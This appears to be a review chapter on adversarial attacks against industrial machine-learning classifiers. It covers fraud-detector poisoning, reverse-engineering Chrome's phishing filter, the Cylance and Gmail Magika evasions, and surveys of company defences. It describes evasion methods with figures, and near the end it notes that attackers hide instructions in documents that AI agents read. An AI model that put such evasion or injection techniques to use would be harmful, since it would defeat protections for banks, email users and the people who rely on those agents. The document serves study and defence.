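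Later that year, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, showed that poisoning could work against online banking. They added artificial frauds to legitimate transactions from two real bank datasets. Their simulated thief imitated the usual transfers of 30 victims and first tested each fraud on a home-made copy of the bank's detector. When the real detector passed a fraud, the bank labelled it legitimate and later retrained the detector on it. The detector gradually learned to accept such transfers, so the thief could steal larger amounts.

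A thief with full knowledge of the detector stole up to €1 million unnoticed. A thief with partial or no knowledge was caught in 55% to 91% of cases, but still stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and the strategy. Handling many payments did little to protect a bank, because the thief only had to change how the detector treated 30 customers.

Paladini and colleagues altered random legitimate transactions to resemble a thief's, found the ones the detector missed, and retrained it with those labelled as fraud. Against a thief with limited knowledge, this defence usually cut the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%, and sometimes stopped the attack completely. It helped one of the detectors less, and occasionally made that one worse. It also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, a serious drawback for a bank whose alarms are already mostly false.

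For stolen cards, Lunghi and colleagues' ranking is probably still right. Some of the simulated attacks on bank accounts lasted a couple of months, but a card thief usually has much less time before somebody blocks the card. Imitating a victim also requires the account's history, which a thief might get by infecting the victim's computer but not from a card number alone. The two threats are hard to separate, though, because any fraud that evades the detector and goes unreported becomes a wrong label in the next round of training.

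### Card fraud as a repeated game

Card companies were interested in this research before most of these studies were published. In a 2016 talk, *Machine Learning Techniques for Class Imbalances & Adversaries*, Brendan Herger described work at Capital One. The company's Data Innovation Lab had surveyed research on rare events and on people who try to subvert a model, and had tried many of the published methods.

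The following year, Frankie Zeager, Aksheetha Sridhar and Nathan Fogal, master's students at the University of Virginia, studied card fraud as a game like the one Dalvi and colleagues had used for spam. According to the university, they trained a logistic regression classifier on real data and worked out which strategy would get the most fraudulent payments past it. They assumed that the fraudster would use that strategy next and adjusted the classifier in advance.

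In *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, Mead, Lewris and colleagues (2018) reported that classifiers that anticipated a simulated fraudster did better over repeated rounds than one that stayed the same. The fraudster always did what the researchers had predicted, so the result shows that anticipation helps when the prediction is right, but it is little evidence of how the classifiers would do against a fraudster who behaved differently.

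Mead and colleagues, also at Virginia, let the simulated fraudster learn by trial and error instead. With advice from Capital One, they built a simple classifier from samples of nearly 86 million card transactions from a major financial institution, about 0.1% of them fraudulent. Each stolen card cost the fraudster $50. A small payment earned $5 and a large one $50, and the card stopped working after at most five payments. The fraudster had 200 cards to use in learning the best sequence of payments.

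When the classifier's threshold stayed the same, the fraudster learned the best sequence fairly quickly. Changing the threshold after every 64 cards made the fraudster slightly less successful, and changing it after every 16 helped more, but more frequent changes brought no clear benefit.

This defence is easy to apply, because the bank doesn't need new labels to move a threshold. But lowering it also blocks more honest payments, and Mead and colleagues didn't measure how many. Their classifier was also weak. It used only three features, and given one fraudulent and one honest payment, it would have scored the fraudulent one higher only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A fraudster might find a better classifier harder to learn, or might have more to gain from learning it.

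### When the company doesn't know the fraudster's costs

Dalvi and colleagues' game assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose. A bank doesn't know what a thief paid for a card or how much risk the thief will accept. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2019), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their method, adversarial risk analysis, treats the fraudster's costs, gains and beliefs as uncertain. The company simulates many possible fraudsters, works out the best disguise for each, and uses the share who would choose a disguise as its probability:

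P(x′ | fraud, after disguise) = the sum of P(x | fraud) × P(the fraudster changes x into x′), over every original payment x

Suppose a fraudster who wants to make a $900 payment might make a $90 one instead to avoid attention. Without disguises, payments like the $900 one would make up 10% of fraud, and payments like the $90 one 2%. If the bank knew that every fraudster would switch, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game, it would expect the $90 payments to make up 12% of fraud and the $900 payments none of it. If only 40% of the simulated fraudsters would switch, each kind would make up 6% (2% + 0.4 × 10% for the $90 payments and 0.6 × 10% for the $900 ones).

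The bank therefore stays suspicious of both, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' filter let undisguised spam through. But the bank still has to guess the range of possible fraudsters. If no simulated fraudster would choose a certain disguise, the method gives that disguise no weight, even if real fraudsters use it often.

Another way to handle uncertainty is to flag payments at random, with a probability that depends on their features. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) works out the best probabilities when the company isn't sure what kind of attacker it faces. In an illustration with 284,807 card transactions, the company flagged payments less often as false alarms became more expensive. The illustration used real transactions but replaced the frauds among them with abstract attackers who adapted to the classifier, so it doesn't show how well the method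 would catch real thieves.

### Simulated fraudsters that learn from each payment

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) tried to model a more realistic attacker in *FRAUD-RLA*. They divided the features of a payment into those the fraudster controls, those the fraudster knows but can't change, and those the fraudster can't see. A reinforcement learning program receives the known, unchangeable features and chooses values for the controllable ones. It gets a reward of 1 if the detector approves the payment and 0 if not, and uses the result to adjust its choices for the next payment. It starts without any examples of honest payments and has to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that already work.

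They compared it with a simpler attack that studies a sample of honest payments and imitates them. Both attacks targeted a neural network and a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Each classifier had a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows the share of fraudulent payments that got through when the fraudster had little control. For the artificial payments, the fraudster couldn't see the history of either the customer or the shop's terminal. For the real ones, the fraudster controlled a quarter of the features and couldn't see half of them.

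| Data and classifier | Learning attack, first 300 payments | Learning attack, all 4,000 payments | Best imitation attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, random forest | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Artificial, neural network | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | 88% | 96% | 26% |

The two classifiers were almost equally good at catching ordinary fraud. The random forest caught 82% in the artificial data and 91% in the real data, and the neural network caught 81% and 90%. Tests on past fraud alone would not have revealed that one was much easier to fool. Lowd and Meek had also found this problem with spam filters.

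The random forest's result on the artificial data is more encouraging than it may seem, because the model missed 18% of ordinary fraud even without the attack. The fraudster's 4,000 attempts at learning its weaknesses added only about ten percentage points. The attack did better on the real data, which were payments by European cardholders in September 2013. But the publisher had transformed the features to hide their meaning, so Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which ones the fraudster controlled. A real fraudster might control the least useful ones.

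The simulation also made learning easier than it would be in practice. The program immediately received the result of each payment attempt, and the classifier never changed. Mead and colleagues' results suggest that even small changes to the classifier would have slowed the program's learning. The reward also did not depend on the amount, so a $1 payment counted as much as a $1,000 one, and a high success rate might not mean much money was stolen.

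The assumption that fraudsters know little about their victims has better support. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) modelled fraudsters' behaviour using real industrial data and found that they had limited knowledge of the cards they stole. Lunghi also used the model to generate artificial frauds for training classifiers. These worked only about as well as those from other leading methods, so modelling the fraudster had no clear advantage over simpler ways of dealing with class imbalance.

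*FRAUD-RLA* also doesn't include the price of cards. If a fraudster loses a card with each rejected payment, 4,000 attempts would use up 2,880 cards at a 28% success rate, but only 120 at a 97% success rate. A bank that can't stop a fraudster from learning to evade its classifier can still make that learning more expensive by blocking cards quickly and choosing a classifier that takes many attempts to fool.

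## Detectors of malware and phishing pages

A card thief may lose a card with each failed attempt, but people who write malware (malicious software) can often test it without losing anything. Antivirus programs and web browsers do at least part of their detection on the customer's own computer, so an attacker can install the same program and try one version after another until one goes undetected. The company doesn't see these tests, so it can't cut the attacker off, give misleading answers or learn from the versions that failed. Lowd and Meek's strongest attack on a spam filter took more than 60,000 test messages, which an email provider might notice, but an attacker could run that many tests on their own machine using only computer time.

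Companies accept this risk partly for speed. A browser has to check every page its user opens, and it has little computing power to spare. In *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (Chromium Blog, 2021), Google announced that Chrome's phishing detection had become 50 times faster and used less battery.

Attackers can disguise an item only in ways that still let it do its job. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* that an altered phishing page has to both look right and work, whereas an altered picture only has to look right and altered malware only has to work. A phisher who removes the password box might get past a detector, but wouldn't collect any passwords. Malware has no appearance to preserve, so its author can add a lot of irrelevant content as long as the program still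 runs.

### Google's phishing filter in Chrome

*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes a machine learning classifier that analysed millions of pages a day to keep Google's phishing blacklist up to date. Chrome also had a smaller classifier on the user's computer for pages that weren't on the list yet. If it scored a page at 0.5 or higher, Chrome asked Google's servers to check the address. Otherwise the page opened normally.

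In 2016 Liang, Su and colleagues took this smaller classifier apart in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*. It used logistic regression with 2,130 weights. One was a fixed starting value, and each of the others belonged to a rule with up to four features, drawn from the page's address, structure and text:

log-odds = starting value + the sum, over the rules, of (weight × the product of the rule's feature values)

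score = e^(log-odds) / (1 + e^(log-odds))

A missing feature has a value of 0, so a rule counts only if the page has every feature in the rule. Google had scrambled the features to hide them, but Liang and colleagues worked out 81% of them, enough to decode 85% of the rules completely.

They then disguised 100 real phishing pages, either by adding features typical of legitimate pages or by removing suspicious ones. Each method got all 100 pages past the filter in the latest version of Chrome. Adding features is the same as the good word attack, except that the attacker can read the weights instead of inferring them from test messages. Adding six terms to one fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. In log-odds, the score fell from 6.57 to −0.95, or about 1.25 per term, and the filter lets through any page that scores below zero.

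Lei and colleagues objected that some of these disguises might spoil the page's appearance or stop it from working. In their own study, they made only changes that preserved the page's appearance and function, and the screenshots before and after were identical. They also varied how much the attacker knew. Google retrained the filter daily, so an attacker might know the rules but not the current weights.

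The researchers started with 305 phishing pages that Google's filter caught. They tested whether their disguises would also work against TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender, whose workings they knew nothing about. TrafficLight caught only 32 of the 305 original pages, so they tested only the disguised versions of those 32.

| What the attacker knew about Google's filter | Disguised pages that passed Google's filter | Disguised pages that passed Bitdefender's |
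| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and weights | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 |
| Only the score of each page | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 |

The best-informed attack did worst against Bitdefender because it made very few changes, all tailored to Google's rules. An attacker who knew less had to change more of the page, and those changes were more likely to affect another detector too.

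Even the least-informed attacker in this test could see exact scores, because Lei and colleagues had modified their copy of the browser to display them. Exact scores are a large part of what a company reveals to attackers when it puts the detector on customers' machines. Retraining the detector every day doesn't hide them, because attackers receive each new version too.

The 305 pages came from a sample of 3,000 phishing sites. The other 2,695 got past Google's filter without any special disguise, although Google's blacklist may have stopped some of them. Most of these phishers would therefore have gained nothing from a sophisticated attack on the filter.

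As a defence, Lei and colleagues proposed comparing the structure of each new page with phishing pages that the detector had recently caught. The method recognised all 915 disguised pages, but only because the original of each was available for comparison. A phisher who tests in private never has to publish the original. The test also doesn't show how often the method would flag legitimate pages.

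Neither study records a response from Google or Bitdefender. Google later changed the filter, though we can't tell whether the research prompted it. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, which examined Chrome's code from 2019 to 2023, found that Google had added visual features and a model it could update separately from the browser. Miao, Feng and colleagues tested the newer image classifier in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) and bypassed it completely with pages that still looked convincing. Fairly simple defences made the classifier much harder to fool, even when the attacker had the model.

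### Added text in Cylance's antivirus software

The antivirus company Cylance used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber revealed that adding certain text to a malicious program usually made Cylance's product treat it as harmless. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an unsophisticated attacker could do this without rewriting the malware.

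The attack reportedly succeeded with about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. CERT, which publishes warnings about security flaws, thought an attacker would need little effort in either case.

Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day it became public, and had sent customers an automatic fix by 21 July. The fix had three parts:

- The software now checked for signs that somebody had tampered with a file's features.
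- The model could detect when certain features had too much influence on the result.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The second part deals with the weakness of Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, which gave a few words too much weight.

Cylance said it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability, but CERT doubted that the fix was that simple. It expected the remaining features to still give attackers many ways to evade detection, and advised customers to use other layers of detection too. CERT based this expectation mostly on neural networks for tasks such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether files were harder to manipulate than the inputs to those networks. BlackBerry Cylance (2019), which was by then on its sixth generation of models, maintained that machine learning was still the most effective tool against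 malware.

Detectors built on language models may have a similar problem, because they also process text that the attacker wrote. For example, Cisco Talos's hidden text changed GPT-4o mini's verdict on a phishing email. Hidden text in a program could presumably have the same effect on a model that examines the program's code.

### Do attackers need gradients?

Most research on fooling neural networks uses gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each part of an item would raise or lower its score, and anyone who has the model can calculate it. For a spam filter that scores a message by adding up word weights, the gradient is the list of weights.

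Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this research had drifted away from the problems companies face. Thousands of papers had shown that machine learning models were vulnerable, but practitioners were still sceptical. The researchers, who came from both universities and industry, drew some of their evidence from a security company's phishing detector, which had missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month. They published 100 of those pages, and some used simple tricks that require no knowledge of the model, such as a blurry logo or a patterned background.

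*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a phishing detector at a company it calls Sigma. The detector compares the appearance of a page with the real pages of well-known brands. If the page is identical to a brand's real page, the detector treats it as legitimate. If the page strongly resembles the brand's without being identical, the detector blocks it. Pages with little resemblance are treated as somebody else's and let through. Pages in between also get through, but an analyst checks them later. A phisher therefore wants a page that looks enough like PayPal's to fool a customer but not enough to be blocked, which is why a blurry logo might work.

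The phishing pages that Draganovic and colleagues obtained from Sigma all came from the middle group. A page disguised well enough to fall into the group with the lowest resemblance would never have reached an analyst. If the 100 pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' collection came from a similar queue, the collection would lack the best-disguised pages. It is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better.

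If simple tricks succeed, attackers have no reason to try more difficult ones, so we can learn little from their choice about whether a detector could withstand a stronger attack. Once a company's detector learns to recognise blurry logos, phishers have a reason to try stronger attacks.

How much this matters depends on whether attackers can access the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers detectors that watch a company's network for intruders. It repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, and explains that outsiders can't see these models and aren't supposed to be able to query them. Attackers have much more access to an antivirus program sold to the public.

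Publishing the model also removes those obstacles, as happened with part of Gmail's malware detection. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies each file's type and then sends the file to a suitable scanner. One program it uses to identify file types is a neural network called Magika, which Google had released for anyone to use. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that Gmail was using exactly the published version, so they could calculate its gradients on their own computers.

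Attackers could fool Magika, which Gmail used to identify file types, instead of the malware scanners. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for another type of file, Gmail would send it to a scanner that wasn't looking for malicious PDFs. Changing just 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika 90% of the time. Most of the tests covered only Magika, so 90% isn't the share of malware that would have reached an inbox. But with Gmail's permission, the researchers confirmed that malware disguised this way could get through the whole system.

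Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, present this as a case where using gradients would be an attacker's easiest option, because hiding what malware does from a specialised scanner usually takes a lot of work. But researchers carried out this attack, so it isn't evidence that criminals do the same.

Google has since put a stronger version of the classifier into Gmail. Against this version, even an attacker with a lot of resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. That number allows a comparison between the two versions, but it isn't a practical limit, since a malware author can change thousands of bytes. The defence also depends on Google keeping a small part of the system secret, much as it hid Gmail's spam scores. Nasr and colleagues wanted to make the classifier hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences, and they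 didn't claim to have solved the problem.

### Do people notice altered phishing pages?

A phishing page that gets past the software still has to fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pages do. They showed 470 people screenshots of 15 pages each and asked them to judge which were legitimate. Seven of the 15 were. For half the participants, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. For the rest, four were phishing pages that the researchers had altered to get past their own detector, and four were real ones from Apruzzese and colleagues' collection.

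The researchers had altered pages in four ways. Three of the changes, including adding a background image, left pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages. The fourth, adding spelling mistakes, made people more suspicious. Participants also found the real phishing pages that had evaded the commercial detector easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages, so the phishers' simple tricks probably fooled fewer people.

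Disguising phishing pages to evade a detector can benefit the phisher even if fewer visitors fall for them. In an invented example, 1,000 people visit each of ten pages. If the detector blocks nine pages and 10% of visitors to the tenth enter their passwords, the phisher gets 100 passwords. If all ten pages are disguised and get through, but only 6% of visitors enter their passwords, the phisher gets 600.

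People who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising fake versions of it, perhaps because they were overconfident. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more careful than they would be at home. In another study, Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants what to look for. Some of the pages that had evaded Sigma's detector fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while others fooled few people. A company could use such tests to decide which of its detector's mistakes to fix first.

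### Malware that every product missed at first

Malware researchers have long lacked a good public collection of files that evade detection. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled one for *EMBER2024* using VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. The full dataset has 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. It includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no product detected at first but at least five detected when VirusTotal rescanned them a month or more later.

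Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees on the first year of files and tested it on the next twelve weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues noted that many uses require a rate below 0.1%, so 1% would be too high for many companies.

They also tested how well the classifier separated different groups of malware from the same 303,000 harmless files. The last column summarises its precision across all levels of recall, with 1 being perfect.

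| Malware in the test | Number of malicious files | Precision across all levels of recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All malware from the final twelve weeks | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| Families of malware absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.572 |

Some of the fall from 0.997 to 0.572 is due to class imbalance, because half the files in the first test were malicious, compared with about 2% in the challenge test. The new families are a better comparison, since they were even rarer than the challenge files, and the classifier did much better on them. The files that had evaded the antivirus products were therefore hard to detect for reasons beyond being rare or new.

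*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also calls the drop on the challenge set substantial. Joyce and colleagues hadn't tuned their classifier, so a commercial product might do better. But their classifier did about as well on ordinary malware as earlier benchmark classifiers, and a company that looked only at that result could easily have thought the problem was almost solved.

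Security companies have supported this kind of research for some time. Endgame backed the first EMBER dataset in 2018, and employees of CrowdStrike and Cisco helped with the new one. But most of EMBER's users seem to be academics. In a sample of papers that cited the first dataset, 82% of the authors' affiliations were academic and 18% were in industry.

The challenge set probably leaves out the most evasive malware, because the labels come from the antivirus products themselves. If none of them flagged a file on the later scan, Joyce and colleagues labelled it harmless. A classifier that correctly flagged malware they had all missed would therefore be marked as making a false positive.

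## What companies said about attacks on their models

In all seven cases, the companies ran classifiers that someone stood to gain from defeating. Many other companies use machine learning for jobs such as forecasting sales, where it is less obvious who would attack the model or why. When researchers began surveying companies more broadly, around 2020, they found that most knew little about attacks on their models and had no specific defences.

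### Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports what Microsoft learned from interviews with 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were in cybersecurity, and most of the others were in healthcare, government, consulting or banking. At each organisation, the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security, who were sometimes the same person.

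All 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried more about malware and targeted phishing emails and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Three government organisations gave no clear answer about their defences. Twenty-two of the other 25 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance.

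Each organisation also chose the attack that would affect it most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations that chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by studying its answers | 6 |
| Model inversion | Uses a model's answers to recover private information | 4 |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave | 4 |
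| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | Alters an item so that a trained model gets it wrong | 2 |

The choices add up to 29, so there is a small error somewhere in the count.

Evasion caused most of the trouble in the earlier cases but got only two votes here, perhaps because the question asked about the most harmful attack, not the most common. An email provider can let a few spam messages through without much harm, but a poisoned filter might block everybody's mail. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning was also better known because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started posting abuse on Twitter within a day of its release in 2016, after users had sent it abusive messages. A financial technology company feared that somebody could in the same way make its software give customers bad recommendations.

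At least seven of the ten cybersecurity firms must have said they lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems, because only three organisations said they secured theirs and the three that gave no clear answer were all in government. The paper doesn't compare cybersecurity firms with the rest, but this result is surprising for firms whose business is stopping attackers. We don't know whether any of them made spam filters or malware detectors. Any that did may have thought of frequent retraining as ordinary maintenance rather than a way of securing a model.

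Some organisations expected their suppliers to secure their models. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries from companies like Google had been tested against attacks, and one customer of a cloud service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Microsoft sold such a service, so it had a commercial reason to find out what customers wanted.

### How many practitioners had met an attack

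Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said somebody had got around one of their AI systems or workflows, but the researchers found that only five of the descriptions were about attacks on machine learning.

| What the respondents described | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Evasion | 3 |
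| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

The count of five may be too high. Two of the evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused them deliberately. The third was about job seekers using spam to improve their chances. In the clearest case of poisoning, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

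The five also don't include a kind of probing familiar to spam teams, which didn't fit any of the attacks in the questionnaire. In answer to a later question about membership inference, one respondent wrote that users had tried different comments to see what would trigger the company's spam and abuse models, then shared what they learned with others. Another respondent said that one family of malware had become so common in the training data that it made a model worse, but blamed a badly configured filter and didn't consider it an attack.

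Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges. Respondents mentioned attacks on machine learning 21 times, ordinary security problems 35 times and worries about data 52 times. About half the respondents thought an attack on their own AI systems in the next year was unlikely.

Respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about every kind of attack in the questionnaire. Those who expected to become a target were more worried about poisoning and evasion. Whether a respondent's system had already been circumvented made no detectable difference to their level of worry, perhaps because so few of those incidents were attacks on machine learning.

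The 15 respondents from IT security companies were more concerned than the rest about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. The researchers made this comparison for five attacks, so some differences could have appeared by chance. Only the difference for backdoors (p = 0.002) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, not those for evasion (p = 0.02) or membership inference (p = 0.026).

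The respondents were probably more aware of attacks on models than most practitioners. Grosse and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and online communities, including one for users of a toolkit for testing models against attacks. Nine people looked at the survey but declined to take it because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to them. But up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the number of attacks reported.

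### Why so few had defences

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, studied what kept companies from defending their models against attacks. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. The recruitment didn't mention security, to avoid drawing more applicants who were interested in it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

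Managers and clients rarely required participants to defend their models against attacks, and company security courses covered topics like passwords and phishing. Participants who wanted to learn more had to rely on podcasts, which gave little detail, or on research papers, which they found hard to understand and harder to apply. Their colleagues in security seldom worked with them, and one participant from a bank said the teams lived in "two different sets of worlds".

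Some participants wrongly believed they were safe. One worked for a company that let customers query its models over the internet, but thought evasion would require breaking into its internal systems. Others understood the risk but had no time or money to deal with it. One estimated that hiring three or four specialists would cost millions of dollars a year. Another said a bank would refuse a defence that made its model less accurate, because the bank would lose money.

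The exception was a data scientist in defence intelligence, who said their team saw attacks "all the time" and had to convince data suppliers that the attacks were real. The other participants estimated property prices, forecast sales and transcribed phone calls, and none described a job that involved catching spam, fraud or malware. The interviews are good evidence about what stops a sales forecaster from defending a model, but a bank's fraud team may have quite different problems.

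Some of these companies may also have been right to do nothing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many attacks are too unlikely to justify a defence that costs money and reduces accuracy, and that measures outside the model are sometimes better. Mobile phone carriers, for example, had defeated cloning mostly through authentication. But the argument applies only when an attack is unlikely or a better measure is available, and Gmail could not assume that spam was unlikely.

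### Why spam and fraud teams cared earlier

General surveys of machine learning practitioners can easily miss a strong demand among a few of them for models that withstand attackers. Suppose one practitioner in twenty works on spam or fraud and faces attackers every week. A random survey of 139 people would include about seven such practitioners, so 95% of respondents could truthfully report no attacks. The Bell Atlantic staff who helped organise the 1997 fraud workshop would have been in a similar minority.

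*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Almost half (48.1%) said that outsiders couldn't send anything to the model, and 39.5% said that they could. Lowd and Meek's active attacks took at least 3,083 test messages, and at most about 24% of the respondents allowed that many queries. An email provider is more exposed than most companies because it has to accept messages from strangers.

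Spam filters also learn from those messages. In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, which would make poisoning much harder. That figure probably overstates how safe companies are, because about 10% of those respondents took more than three-quarters of their training data from public sources, where an attacker might be able to change it before the company collected it.

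Respondents' knowledge of AI security made no detectable difference to how much access they gave outsiders. Grosse and colleagues suggested that the business model or the application might determine this instead. If so, companies like Google and Facebook could become interested in attacks on machine learning without reading about them, because their products were open to strangers, including spammers.

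Some of the demand is also hard to see because companies use different terms for it. A fraud team measures stolen money and blocked customers, and may never describe a thief's change of tactics as an attack on machine learning. Companies also keep some information secret. One person refused to take part in the 2022 survey because of confidentiality, and Google disguised the results in its paper on harmful ads. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, but respondents may still leave out the details that would show what happened. Secrecy doesn't explain the answers of the many people who had never heard of such attacks.

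### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found similar gaps, but in very small samples. For *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) interviewed six people and surveyed 14 at banks and consultancies. They asked about AI that helps gather and analyse information about attackers, not the fraud detectors that approve payments. Four of the 14 said they had directly encountered adversarial risks. Karaosman and colleagues found little monitoring of the models or testing against attack, and thought defenders underestimated what attackers could do.

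Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. With only 12 people, one or two different answers could have changed this result, but it fits the 2022 survey, in which knowing about the attacks predicted concern much more consistently than knowing about machine learning did.

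*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks is about evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. It also cites an earlier study in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24% hadn't heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned.

Companies' requests have changed little since Microsoft's interviews. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society which measures would improve AI security most for their cost. A shared collection of trusted tools and guidance ranked first, followed by standards for testing systems by attacking them, then plans for responding to incidents. A standard vocabulary ranked ninth. The leaders were considering AI security in general, so their answers don't show how many wanted classifiers that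 are harder to evade.

### Records of real attacks

Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, like the one the non-profit organisation MITRE already kept for ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE now has one, called ATLAS, which describes attackers' methods and includes case studies. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) counts 31 MITRE case studies in a table updated to July 2026. Some of them come from research papers, so not all 31 were crimes.

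Kakkad and colleagues summarise an early taxonomy by Elham Tabassi of NIST, the US standards agency, and others. It separates attacks during training, such as poisoning, from attacks on a finished model, such as evasion. A taxonomy like this gives companies common names for attacks, but it doesn't show how often each one happens.

Other collections are much larger but cover more than attacks. The OECD's monitor had over 16,600 entries by July 2026, including ethical problems with no attacker. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and reached only 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. Public reports often left out details about the company and what it used the AI for, which made it hard to work out the attacker's motive or how to prevent a repeat.

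Some recorded attacks do involve classifiers like those in the earlier cases. Mink and colleagues mention attackers who poisoned VirusTotal's malware detection so that it flagged harmless files. But Bieringer and colleagues point out that most of the databases rely on news reports rather than reports from the companies themselves. News outlets may cover an unusual attack on a well-known product, but not the spam that gets past filters every day.

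As recently as September 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, by Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, reported "relatively few documented operational incidents" compared with the amount of research on AI security. Like Apruzzese and colleagues, they noted that attackers prefer cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks designed for a particular model. But they reported a growing number of attacks on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read, much as spammers hide text in emails.

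Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, warned that companies may report too little because they fear exposing their intellectual property. An attacker might even target a company to force it to file a revealing report. They suggested learning from European aviation, where people must report certain incidents but are protected from punishment for doing so, and identifying details are removed.

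The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. That duty has applied since August 2026, but amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Providers must report an incident only if it causes certain kinds of harm, so attackers could evade a covered company's classifier every day without the company having to report it.
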